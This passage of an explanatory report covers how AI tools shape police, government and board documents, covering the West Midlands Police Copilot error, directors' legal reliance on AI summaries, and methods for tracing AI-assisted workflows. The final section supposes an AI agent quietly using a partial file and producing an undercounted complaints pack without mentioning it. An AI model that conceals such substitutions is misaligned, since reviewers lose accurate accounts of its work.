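The false match therefore reached the group eight days after the decision, so the group cannot have considered it on 16 October. Cooke concluded that the police had based their recommendation on the potential for wide-ranging protests over national and international events and on the risk of football violence. The MPs gave more weight to the disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi Tel Aviv played Ajax, and called the police's assessment of it the key factor. The two accounts are compatible. The police had expected protests from the start and still planned to admit away fans. They changed their minds after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October and after reading official Dutch reports.

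AI may still have influenced the original decision through the letter of 10 October. The day before, the chair had asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans. The officer in overall command replied that people in Amsterdam "were thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. Dutch police later told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the letter's information came from an AI search, but did not identify which of these claims did.

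Cooke thought the inaccuracies "would of course have been" in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend, even though nobody repeated them at the meeting on 16 October. That is a fair inference about the letter, since one of those commanders wrote it. The inference is much weaker for the West Ham match, because Cooke does not date the Copilot search that produced it.

After strong public criticism of the ban, the chair wanted a written report that the group could use for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The group upheld the ban. The false match was a small part of a long report and may have made no difference. It still mattered, even though the ban was already in place, because the group was entitled to a reconsideration based on real events.

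People at the force made equally serious errors with no known help from AI. The written report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch police told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later described the 5,000 figure as a "professional assumption". More broadly, Cooke found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. He thought it had affected both the content of the police's assessments and how forcefully they presented them. Officers with this bias are less likely to question a convenient search result from any tool.

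Checking whether West Ham had played Maccabi Tel Aviv would have taken a minute or two, and the force had a dedicated intelligence structure that could have caught the errors. But Cooke found that not all the material in the written report had passed through that structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. He concluded that, as a result, the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

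The advisory group could also have asked more questions. The MPs accepted that its members would not want to second-guess the police, but pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. They also thought the group had decided on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. This request let the police strengthen their case, which they did partly with false claims. Someone compiling evidence for a decision that has already been made has little reason to look for anything that contradicts it.

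### What the police told MPs

On 1 December 2025 the MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the reference to the match had come from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the reference had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this and confirmed that the source was Copilot.

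The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it. Staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not initially told him. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs, who had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier, accused him of "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He had told the second hearing that the force had found out what had happened, and he had brought a note on the subject. Apparently neither he nor whoever prepared the note had got a straight answer from the person who did the search.

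Guildford retired in January. The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reported that the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), had promised to examine how the force obtained its information and "what checks were in place". In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure due diligence over the briefing document, according to LBC's *Former West Midlands Police chief facing gross misconduct probe*. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. Because the allegation concerns his oversight of the document, Guildford could face discipline over an AI search that he did not know about.

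Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) lists the recommendations on AI from the inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026. The inspectorate recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks on any intelligence product or risk assessment created with the help of AI. It also recommends that new guidance for safety advisory groups, due by the end of the year, should have event organisers and group members declare their use of AI and always have a person verify AI-generated material.

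The recommendation on quality checks looks more useful than the one on declarations. A declaration depends on the person who used the tool disclosing it, and somebody at West Midlands Police who had used Copilot without authorisation did not tell the chief constable at first. A rule that a second person must check every factual claim in such a report against its source would have caught the West Ham match whether or not anyone had admitted using AI. It would probably have caught the claim about 5,000 officers too. Applying the rule to every document would take a lot of time, so there is reason to decide in advance which ones need it.

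West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work, but British policing as a whole is moving towards wider use. The College of Policing announced in *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) that a national centre for adopting Copilot would open in the autumn. The centre is meant to share prompts, good practice and lessons learned, and the West Ham search would be an obvious lesson to include.

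### When officials use AI to write and to read

Officials can also introduce errors of this kind into their own publications. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five occasions, all by June 2026, when AI errors embarrassed governments after AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents. There may be no recipient with the authority to send such a document back, because the government both writes it and acts on it.

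AI tools are now ordinary office software in parts of government. When an MP asked whether the Home Office had used AI to help draft legislation or policy, the minister confirmed in a written answer that officials may use approved tools, including Copilot, and that the department provides guidance and training (Jones, 2026, *Home Office*). Officials can use such tools to summarise a long submission as easily as to draft a letter.

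This could add an unverified step after the sender has finished checking. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example sends its regulator an accurate return. Page 3 gives the number of complaints, and a note on page 40 explains that the number excludes complaints made by phone. An official has an AI tool summarise the return, the summary omits the note, and the official compares the insurer favourably with competitors that counted phone complaints. The regulator is misled even though every check at the insurer worked. The official does have the full return, though, and can compare the summary with it.

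A regulator's AI tool can also do useful checks, such as adding up the figures in thousands of returns or finding that a company has described the same event differently in two filings. But it can't replace the insurer's own check of the return against the letters and recordings unless the regulator gives it evidence beyond the return, such as complaints that customers sent directly to the regulator.

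## How does AI-assisted material reach a board, and what may directors rely on?

A company director can use an AI tool to shorten her board papers after their writers have finished checking them, much as the official did with the insurer's return. *Information oversight and modern duty of care*, a note by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, points out that managers already select and condense what the board sees. AI adds more rounds of condensing, some of them where no manager can see the result.

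### The path of a board paper

Suppose a manufacturer is thinking of buying a smaller rival. Analysts collect the rival's figures, a manager drafts a paper recommending the purchase, and an executive approves it. The company secretary, who organises the board's meetings and records, puts it in the pack with the other papers. The directors read the pack, meet and decide, and the secretary writes the minutes. AI can enter at every stage:

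| Stage | What an AI tool may do | What a checker would compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' data | Extract figures from the rival's accounts and contracts | The accounts and contracts |
| Management's draft | Turn the analysts' notes into a paper | The notes and the figures behind them |
| Executive approval | Summarise the draft for the executive | The full draft |
| Company secretary's pack | Condense a long paper into a short one | The approved paper |
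| Director's reading | Summarise the pack or suggest questions | The pack |
| Minutes | Transcribe the meeting and draft the minutes | The recording, or a person's own notes |

The last three come after the executive's approval. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, suggests that company secretaries use AI to condense long papers into clear summaries for directors. If the secretary does this, the board reads a text the executive has not approved, though the secretary can at least send the summary to the paper's author before the pack goes out.

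When a director privately uses a chatbot to summarize a board paper, no one else checks the summary. The manager who wrote the paper doesn't know the summary exists, so he can't object if it leaves out the main risk. Each director may come to the meeting having read a different summary, while the manager assumes they have all read his paper.

### How many directors use AI on their papers?

The Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) and a company called Orgbrain jointly published the largest of the recent academic surveys. Of the 777 serving board members who responded, three out of four said they used AI tools in some form in their board work, according to NHH's *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*. Some use AI daily for preparation and analysis, and others only have it draft agendas or summarise papers.

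American figures are higher, but they come from sellers of board software. Diligent, which markets an "AI Board Member", and the magazine Corporate Board Member surveyed 104 directors of US public companies. Morrison (2026), in *AI*, reports that 82% had used generative AI in connection with their board responsibilities in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Summarising board materials was among the most common uses. More than half said their company had no policy on directors' use of AI. OnBoard (2026), another seller, put use among directors at 92%. Both sellers benefit if boards believe that other boards already use AI, and directors who like software are probably more willing to answer a software company's questions.

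Surveys that ask about the board as a whole get much lower numbers. In a 2025 survey of 638 US directors by the accounting firm PwC, 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight work. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), describes a "two-speed" pattern in which individual directors experiment informally while boards hold back. That would explain most of the gap between 35% and 82%.

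A majority of directors in Norway and the United States therefore probably use AI for some board work. The more important figure, how many read a summary instead of the board paper, is unknown. The Irish Examiner's *AI skills vary among Irish business chiefs* reports that 76% of Irish directors said AI summaries should only supplement their own reading, but what they do in practice may differ.

Companies also don't seem to know whether their directors use AI, and they can't arrange a check for a step they don't know about. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) describes a July 2026 survey in which most respondents were unsure whether their directors used advanced technology tools at all.

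### What may directors rely on?

Directors can't redo the whole company's work, so the law lets them rely on other people. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects them when they rely on outside experts, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. Good faith is the most important and trickiest condition, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018).

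A management paper with AI-written paragraphs is still a report from an officer, so section 141(e) probably covers a director who relies on it without knowing about a mistake. A summary she made herself with a chatbot fits the section poorly, because no officer presented it to the company and the section requires an outside expert to be a "person" selected with care.

Australian law has a similar rule with an extra condition. Under section 189 of the Corporations Act, a court presumes that a director's reliance on an employee or expert was reasonable if the director acted in good faith and made an "independent assessment" of the information. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, concluded in his lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the expert must be a human being. The expert may use AI, but the director may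 then need grounds to believe that the expert uses it competently. Bell also wondered how anyone could independently assess advice without knowing the data or the reasoning behind it.

The leading case on how carefully directors must read is ASIC v Healey (2011). The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, sued directors of the Centro property group for approving accounts that listed large debts due within a year as long-term. Management and the outside auditors had also missed the error. The court still held the directors liable, because they knew or should have known about the debts and could have spotted the mistake by reading the accounts with that in mind. Justice Middleton accepted that directors may leave the preparation of accounts to others, but held that each director must take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the information available,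 understand it, and make further enquiries if something in the accounts calls for them.

An AI summary based on Centro's accounts alone would have repeated the wrong classification of its debts, since nothing in the accounts contradicted it. The directors' own knowledge of the debts could have exposed the error, but a director who reads only a summary has fewer details to compare with what she remembers.

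Directors may, however, rely on management "without verification" unless they know, or with ordinary care should have known, facts that make reliance unsafe. Justice Lee restated this rule on 5 March 2026 in ASIC v Bekier, a Federal Court of Australia case about how the casino company Star Entertainment handled money-laundering risks. He found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties, but dismissed the case against seven non-executive directors, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the seven were entitled to expect those two executives to bring them serious risks, and that neither did.

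Directors have to enquire when something looks wrong, but a fluent AI-assisted paper with an invented figure usually looks fine. They may therefore approve a purchase on a false basis and still keep their legal protection. So somebody in management has to check the facts before the paper goes into the board pack.

### Has a court ruled on reliance on AI?

No court appears to have decided whether a director who relied on AI output was entitled to do so. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes Bekier as the first Australian case to discuss AI in a board setting, but its outcome did not depend on anyone's use of AI. The directors had argued that nobody could be expected to read hundreds of pages before each meeting. Justice Lee rejected this argument and made some general comments on AI in doing so. In August 2026, Maddocks' *The unread board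 pack* (2026) told Australian directors that there were still no specific legal rules about relying on AI summaries.

The nearest American case is a contract dispute. Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, had bought a studio and would owe a further $250 million if the studio's next game sold well. Krafton's lawyers warned its chief executive that dismissing the studio's leaders would not remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. He then consulted ChatGPT, followed almost all of its recommendations and later deleted the chat logs. In March 2026 Vice Chancellor Will, who also decided Leiske, found that Krafton had breached the agreement by dismissing the three executives without valid cause and taking control of the studio. She reinstated the studio's chief executive, according to *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger,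 2026). She did not have to decide whether a director can claim protection for relying on a chatbot. A director who claimed it after ignoring her own lawyers would struggle to show good faith.

In a lecture, Bell gave the clearest indication of how a judge might approach the question. Australia's business judgment rule protects a director who makes an informed decision in good faith and rationally believes it is in the company's interests. Bell thought it "extremely doubtful" that the rule would protect someone who simply adopted an AI tool's recommendation. But he said he would mostly pose questions without answering them, since they might come before him in court. *AI governance* (Lumsden, 2026) presents his view more firmly, as an important legal development.

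Some academics argue that directors may one day breach their duties by *not* using AI, because directors must inform themselves and AI makes more information available. Bell accepts that consulting AI may sometimes help a director show that she was well informed, but he finds it too prescriptive to expect boards to search everything on the internet. This seems right, because boards often decide under time pressure and need only enough reliable information to make the decision.

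### What do the chief executive and finance chief certify?

The officers who run a US public company have a more demanding duty than its directors. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to each sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. Each certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement and its financial information fairly presents the company's condition. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, have designed those controls so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated whether the controls work.

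An officer who did not know that an AI tool had invented a figure may have given the first part of the certificate honestly, because that part covers only what she knows. The part about controls is harder to defend. If an AI tool extracts figures for the quarterly report and nobody compares them with the ledgers, a competent evaluation should have found that gap. The officers must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant deficiency in the controls over financial reporting. This disclosure is one of the few ways a board might learn of an unverified AI step before it causes an error.

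Section 302 does not apply to ordinary board papers. A paper recommending the purchase of a rival needs no certificate, even if far more money depends on it than on a line in the quarterly report. Bell suggests that boards fill this gap with a policy requiring management to say whether and how it used AI in a paper, and what verification it did. Lumsden, in a similar list, asks what testing the system has had. Bell's question about verification is better for a particular paper, because a well-tested tool can still produce errors in that paper.

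### Should directors read summaries?

Justice Lee had some sympathy for directors' complaints about how much they have to read. AICD quotes him as saying that the "modest bundle of papers" of earlier times has become "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of summaries. Directors read what looks central, scan the rest and assume somebody would have highlighted anything alarming. Managers include everything because it protects them from criticism later.

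This is the strongest argument for AI summaries. Suppose page 3 of the paper on the rival says that the purchase will add £4 million a year to profits, and page 61 says that this depends on the rival's largest customer renewing its contract. A tired director may never reach page 61, but a tool can process every page. At Star, some of the relevant information was buried in appendices to the packs, and software might have drawn attention to it.

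But the tool may also leave out the customer, just as the official's summary left out the insurer's note about phone complaints. The director could find such an omission only by reading the paper, so replacing the paper with a summary saves time only if she doesn't check the summary. This is why AICD's *AI use by directors and boards* says that directors "must not" treat AI summaries or analysis as a substitute for their own review. Justice Lee made a similar point in Bekier and added that directors should receive papers they can digest without AI.

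Directors do better to use AI to find things in board papers than to shorten the papers. A director can ask for every page that states an assumption, or for figures that differ from the last paper on the subject, and then open those pages. If the tool has invented something, she will notice at once because it won't be on the page. The tool may still miss a relevant page, but if she also reads the paper, she is no worse off than before. Sharry and colleagues recommend similar uses, such as looking for anomalies in financial reports and preparing questions. Directors should use a tool the company has approved. AICD's *Using AI on board papers* reports law firms' warnings that pasting papers into a public chatbot can expose confidential information and waive legal privilege.

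A simpler remedy is for management to write a better summary. The manager who wrote the paper knows that everything depends on one customer, and an executive can check that the summary mentions it. Every director then reads the same page, and its author can answer for it at the meeting.

### Who checks the minutes?

Minutes should record the key points of discussion and the broad reasons for a decision, but need not be a transcript. An AI tool that drafts them has to choose what was important, and may get this wrong even with a perfect transcript. MinterEllison's *AICD and Governance Institute*, a law firm's summary of those two bodies' joint advice, says the question for boards is whether they "should" use AI for minutes, since they obviously can. Few large British companies seem to have done so. In a poll by GC100, a group of senior company lawyers and secretaries, 92% of respondents had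 not introduced AI into minute-taking, according to Mondaq's *Embracing artificial intelligence*, though this may have changed since.

AICD's *Mitigating risk when using AI in the boardroom* advises boards to limit or turn off transcription during private sessions and legal advice, and to limit or turn off the automatic sending of summaries to directors. A governance professional should always review the output first. That review is an independent check only if the reviewer has something to compare the draft with. Some boards will want to delete the recording soon after the meeting because litigants might obtain it, and Bell mentions a proposal to wipe the chatbot's memory each time. These precautions are sensible, but anyone who checks the draft after the deletion has only notes and memories to compare it with. The secretary should therefore keep her own notes during the meeting and check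 the draft before anyone deletes the recording.

Directors usually approve the minutes at their next meeting, which may be weeks later. Suppose the draft says that the board "discussed the risk of losing the largest customer", when the chair only mentioned it in passing. The directors may not be eager to correct this error, because it makes them look diligent. Courts examine minutes as evidence of how a board reached its decision, so the error could later mislead a judge about whether the directors did their job.

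### Why are there so few public cases?

In Krafton, the nearest public example of AI misleading a company's leadership, a chief executive took a chatbot's advice over his lawyers'. A board may also have voted on the basis of a false AI summary, but no such case has become as well known as Mata has for courts.

This is very weak evidence that such errors are rare. In court, an opponent checks the citations, and a journalist could question Deloitte's report because the government had published it. Board papers are confidential, so the people who could find an error are mostly the managers who wrote them and the directors who relied on them. If a purchase goes badly, the company may blame the market without anyone rechecking page 61.

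The lack of cases does not show that boards are often misled either. Directors question managers in person, and a manager who knows the business may correct a false impression. Outsiders tend to see board papers only after a lawsuit, an official inquiry or a collapse, and that takes time. The accounts in Healey were for 2007, and the judgment came in 2011. At that pace, errors in 2025 board papers would become public around 2029, when many of the directors' own chatbot summaries will probably no longer exist.

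## How is an AI-assisted workflow traced from tool to destination?

Anyone who wants to know how AI shaped a document should ask while the files still exist and the people who worked on it remember what they did. The partner in Leiske had to answer a judge's questions about his brief roughly six months after filing it. A trace made before delivery, or within a few days of it, requires only access to the files and someone with the authority to ask colleagues to show how they made them.

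The example here is an invented bank that records customers' complaint calls. A tool transcribes the calls, a model sorts them by subject, an analyst counts them in a spreadsheet, and a writing tool drafts a commentary on the counts. A manager approves the commentary, and an AI assistant then shortens it for the board. The bank also includes the counts in a return to its regulator.

### Working backwards from the document

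It is better to trace a workflow backward from the delivered document, asking where each part came from, than to start from the IT department's list of AI tools. The list includes only the tools the department knows about, and it doesn't show which of their outputs reached the board. Starting from the document also saves effort, because most of what a bank's AI tools produce never reaches a board or a regulator.

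US auditors work in the same direction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Under its *AS 2201* (2007), an auditor examining a company's financial controls starts with the financial statements, works down to the accounts that could contain a serious error, and only then looks at the processes behind those accounts.

For an AI-assisted document, the procedure could run as follows:

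1. Get the exact version that the recipient received and list its material claims, meaning those that could change what the recipient does if they were wrong. Include figures in charts and statements that something did not happen.
2. Ask whoever put each claim in the document where it came from, and open that source.
3. Write down the step that connects the two: what went in, which person or tool did the work, what came out, and when.
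4. Write down the handoff as well: how the material moved, which version moved, and what the sender and the receiver each believed about its condition.
5. Repeat this from each source until you reach something that exists apart from the workflow, such as a recording, a signed contract or a letter. An AI output is never a place to stop. If the trail ends early, record the gap and don't guess.
6. Pick a real item at the far end and follow it forwards to test the map.

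The bank's board summary includes the sentence "Card-fraud complaints fell by 12% because of our new app alerts." It contains two material claims, one about the size of the fall and one about its cause. The company secretary's office explains that its AI assistant took both from the manager's commentary. The commentary gives 500 complaints for the first quarter and 440 for the second, which is a fall of 12%, and the analyst's spreadsheet has the same figures. The spreadsheet figures come from the labels that the model gave to the calls, the labels come from the transcripts, and the transcripts come from the recordings.

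The claim about the cause can be traced no further than the analyst's prompt. In the approved commentary, the fall "may reflect" the alerts, but the assistant turned this possibility into a fact when it shortened the text. The writing tool had drawn the link from the prompt, which read, "Explain the fall in fraud complaints. We launched app alerts in April." Nobody at the bank had studied what the alerts did. Someone who traced only the number would have reached the recordings and concluded that the sentence was well supported.

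The finished map looks like this:

| Step | What goes in | Who or what does the work | What comes out | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recording | The customer's call | Phone system | Audio file | The audio, for a year |
| 2. Transcription | Audio file | Transcription tool, run by the call centre | Transcript | The transcript, but not the tool's version |
| 3. Sorting | Transcript | Classification model, run by the data team | One subject label per call | The label and the model's version |
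| 4. Counting | Labels | Analyst, in a spreadsheet | 440 card-fraud complaints | The spreadsheet and its edit history |
| 5. Drafting | Counts and the analyst's prompt | AI writing tool | Two-page commentary | The analyst's chat history |
| 6. Approval | Commentary | Complaints manager | Approved commentary | An email containing the word "approved" |
| 7. Shortening | Approved commentary | AI assistant, used by the company secretary's office | One paragraph for the board | The paragraph only |
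| 8. Reporting | Counts from step 4 | Regulatory reporting officer, by copying | Return to the regulator | The return and the date of copying |

The regulator's return and the board's paragraph both depend on steps 1 to 4. If the model mislabels calls at step 3, the error reaches both destinations, and the two documents will still agree. The wrong claim about the alerts reaches only the board. The regulator and the board will receive different numbers if the reporting officer copies the spreadsheet on Monday and the analyst corrects it on Tuesday.

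For each approval, the map should record the manager's name, the date and what she had open when she approved the commentary. Emett and colleagues give an example from accounting. If AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI output, the company is relying on the AI. The company is not relying on it if someone redoes the matching for every entry or for a sample. The record might read "approved" in both cases. Having the spreadsheet open would not prove that the bank's manager made an independent check, but nobody can tell whether she made one without knowing if she had it open.

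### Following one item forwards

A backward trace starts from what got into the document, so it misses anything that was left out. If the transcription tool fails on a call, that call never gets labelled or counted, and no claim in the board paper leads back to it. Somebody has to start from the recordings to find it.

Auditors trace a process with a walkthrough. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor follows a transaction from its origin through the company's processes until it appears in the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. At each important point, she asks the staff what they understand the procedure to require. She also asks probing questions that go beyond the single transaction, so that she learns about other types of transaction and can spot where a necessary control is missing.

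The person tracing the bank's workflow should pick a call from the phone system herself, because staff will naturally offer one that went smoothly, and an awkward call is more informative. Emett and colleagues describe a tool for extracting contract clauses that did well on clean PDFs and much worse on scanned faxes. A test on a clean PDF would have missed the problem.

Suppose she picks a call in Polish from a customer who complained about a fraudulent payment and about waiting 50 minutes to report it. The transcript in the data team's folder is in English. Somebody switched on the phone system's translation feature last year, and nobody mentioned it because they thought of it as part of the phones. The map needs another row for translation between steps 2 and 3. She also finds that the model gives each call only one label. It labelled this one "card fraud", so the complaint about the wait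 isn't counted.

The walkthrough works less well for AI steps than for the systems auditors usually examine. Ordinary accounting software treats similar transactions alike, so an auditor can learn a good deal about the rest by following one. PCAOB's standard accordingly treats an automated control as generally lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided that the controls over the technology itself are effective. But a generative model may translate one call correctly and drop a "not" from the next. Following one call therefore establishes the route fairly well but reveals very little about how often the tools on it make mistakes.

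### What banks have learned from tracing data

Banks have been trying to trace their figures for more than a decade. The 2008 financial crisis showed that many of them could not add up their own risks quickly. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, published principles known as BCBS 239, which led banks to work on "data lineage". The committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) describes data lineage as the ability to trace data from its origin to its final use.

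The auditor's walkthrough shows how one item travelled on one occasion, while a lineage record is supposed to stay complete and up to date. According to the European Central Bank's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024), which sets out its expectations for the large banks it supervises, lineage should help a bank see whether its data checks are in the right places and trace an error to its source in good time. The guide covers internal risk reports as well as returns to supervisors. Under the guide, banks should also keep an overview of applications that staff have built and document manual workarounds. A diagram of official systems would leave out tools like the analyst's spreadsheet at step 4.

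However, the ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018) found that none of the 25 large banks examined had fully implemented the principles. Manual processes were a particular weakness because banks had not fully identified them or had them independently reviewed. Six years later, the ECB found that adequate capabilities were still the exception. The Basel Committee's 2026 newsletter lists old systems, scattered data and the cost of keeping lineage current among the continuing obstacles.

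An organisation that sets out to map every AI-assisted workflow will probably do no better. The ECB's own lineage exercise covered only two data points, following each from the original source through the bank's processes and applications. An ordinary team can finish a similar exercise for the five or ten claims that matter most in one board paper.

Lineage also has a more basic limit when AI writes the text, because it follows fields, such as the number in a particular column, through each system that stores or changes them. It can therefore trace the 440 in the bank's commentary, but not the words "because of our new app alerts", which were never in a column. A bank could have complete lineage for every figure in its board pack and still not know where the explanations came from.

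### Recording sources that a tool may not have used

PROV, a standard from outside finance, works better for text. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published it as a general way to describe where things come from. PROV has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a recording or a draft. An activity, such as transcription, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity.

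W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates these with Betty, a blogger who thinks she has spotted an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the chart's record back to a table of crimes by region, and then to the government dataset and list of regions used to compile the table. The record also shows that Derek compiled it on behalf of a company called Chart Generators Inc. Betty can then compare the chart with the data and ask Derek about it.

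The bank can use two ideas from PROV without using its software. The first is to treat each revision of a document as a new entity, which would keep people from mistaking a check of the first draft for a check of the second. That mistake happened in the Louisiana case, where a clerk checked a motion before the lawyer had Claude rewrite it. The second is that when one agent acts on behalf of another, the one who delegated the work retains some responsibility for the result.

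PROV's most useful distinction for AI is between using a source and deriving something from it. W3C's technical specification, *PROV-DM* (2013), gives the example of a painter who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, the bank's analyst could upload 40 transcripts and ask for a commentary. The log would correctly show that the writing tool received 40 transcripts, but not that any sentence in the commentary came from them, because the model can also produce sentences from patterns it learned in training.

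PROV has a term for derivation but doesn't specify how to establish it. A spreadsheet formula usually shows where a figure came from, but with generated text, someone has to open the transcript and find the passage. A list of sources attached to an AI draft therefore only shows where to look, and the map should mark a claim as derived from a source only after someone has found the supporting passage there.

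### Finding the uses that nobody listed

The translation feature was missing from the map because nobody thought of it as AI. A list of the things AI can do is helpful here. Emett and colleagues sort uses of generative AI into eight capability types, mainly to help organisations choose controls. The types also work well as prompts in an interview, once somebody has turned them into plain questions:

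| COSO's capability type | What to ask about the document | What it turns up at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Did a tool turn speech, scans or letters into text or figures? | The transcription tool |
| Data transformation and integration | Did a tool translate, merge, sort or reformat anything? | The classification model and the phone system's translation feature |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Did a tool match records or make entries? | Nothing |
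| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Did a tool carry out several steps with nobody in between? | Nothing yet |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Did a tool explain a change or predict one? | The writing tool's explanation of the fall |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Did a tool affect which items people looked at? | A filter that discards calls it classes as wrong numbers |
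| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Did a tool find or shorten anything? | The board assistant, and a web search the analyst used to look up the alerts' launch date |
| Human–AI collaboration | Did anyone ask a chatbot for help or accept wording that software suggested? | The manager's email program, which rewrote one paragraph |

The types overlap, and it doesn't matter which row a use falls into as long as somebody asks the question. For example, somebody making such a list could find the wrong-number filter, which runs before the transcription tool. A genuine complaint that the filter discards would never enter the workflow.

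Some uses go unmentioned because people don't want to admit to them. Staff at West Midlands Police and the partner in Leiske used tools without approval, and in each case this came out only after outsiders questioned the document. The July 2026 survey of boards also found that many companies are unsure what tools their directors use. This evidence shows that undeclared use happens at senior levels and in organisations with rules against it, but not how common it is, because such use seldom becomes public unless it causes a visible error.

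Emett and colleagues call such use "shadow AI" and recommend periodic scans or surveys to detect it, but both methods miss a good deal. A scan of network traffic can find visits to a chatbot's website, but it may miss an AI feature inside an approved word processor and won't detect what an employee does on her own phone. A survey finds only the use that people recognise as AI and are willing to report.

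Leaving the word "AI" out of the question works better. When asked "Show me how you made this page," people demonstrate their work, and the tools appear on the screen. The PCAOB also ranks watching people work above asking them as evidence of whether a control works. Inspecting the documents ranks higher still, and redoing the control ranks highest. Asking alone is not sufficient. At the bank, the person tracing the workflow would sit beside the analyst while she prepares the next commentary. She is more likely to be candid if her manager has promised that the purpose is to complete the map and that nobody will be disciplined for what it contains.

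Some ordinary tasks are worth asking about by name because people may overlook the AI involved. Search engines may place an AI-written answer above their results, so a fact "from the web" may have come from that answer rather than from a web page. Meeting software may transcribe and summarise automatically. People also tend to forget using AI for formatting, spelling correction and translation.

Contractors are harder to observe. If the bank sends its overflow calls to an outside call centre, which may transcribe them with a different tool, the map may need a second version of step 2. A contract can require the contractor to list every use of AI in the work and to report changes. The list must cover small tasks too. Deloitte's client had agreed to AI for analysing code but did not know it was used on the citations.

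### What to log

A trace made after the event depends on what the tools and people happened to save. At the bank, the assistant's shortening of the commentary left only the final paragraph, so nobody can tell whether someone instructed it to sound more confident. Emett and colleagues recommend that for areas of significant impact, organisations keep enough information to support an investigation or audit, including prompts, outputs, model versions and settings. For an AI step that feeds a material claim, a useful log would contain:

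- the prompt, together with any standing instructions that the organisation has given the tool
- the input, meaning the exact files or text that the tool received, in the version it received
- the output as the tool returned it, before anyone edited it
- the model version, its settings and any plug-ins, or the product name and date if the vendor does not disclose the version
- the source of each material claim, meaning the passage that supports it and the name of the person who found that passage
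- the editor, and what he or she changed
- the time of the AI step, of each edit and of the handoff

Software can capture most of this automatically, but not the source of a claim. It can log what the tool received, but as PROV's distinction between use and derivation reflects, that doesn't show that the claim came from that material. Someone must compare the claim with the passage before the source entry is reliable.

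Saving the output itself matters more than it would with ordinary software, because the same prompt may not reproduce what the manager at the bank approved.

Logging the model version helps when a vendor changes its software. In the contract-clause case, an update to the vendor's text-recognition software made the results worse, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. A team in this position still has to find the documents it processed with the faulty version. If the log records the version, the team can easily search for them. Otherwise it has to guess when the trouble began and recheck everything since.

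Keeping logs creates privacy and legal risks. Complaint calls contain personal information, and a log that copies the transcripts needs the same protection as the recordings. Litigants may also demand the logs, which gives some organisations a reason to delete them early. But an organisation that deletes them loses its evidence that it did the work carefully. Emett and colleagues advise keeping documentation in proportion to the significance of the use and describe the aim as "traceability, not paperwork". The bank could reasonably keep full logs for the steps behind the regulatory return and the board paper, and very little for routine internal emails.

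### When an AI agent carries out many steps

An AI agent chooses many of its own steps as it works through a task. (In PROV, "agent" has a broader meaning that includes people.) Emett and colleagues describe an AI agent that pulls data from the accounts, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks to staff and compiles their responses into a package for review. The reviewer sees the package, which may result from dozens of steps that no person watched.

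Suppose the bank replaces steps 3 to 7 with an agent and the instruction "Prepare the quarterly complaints pack". In July the agent can't open the file of June transcripts because a colleague has locked it, so it uses a partial copy from mid-June that it finds in another folder. The count comes out too low, but the pack looks just like the previous one. A human analyst might have made the same choice, but she would probably have mentioned it, and people could ask her about it later.

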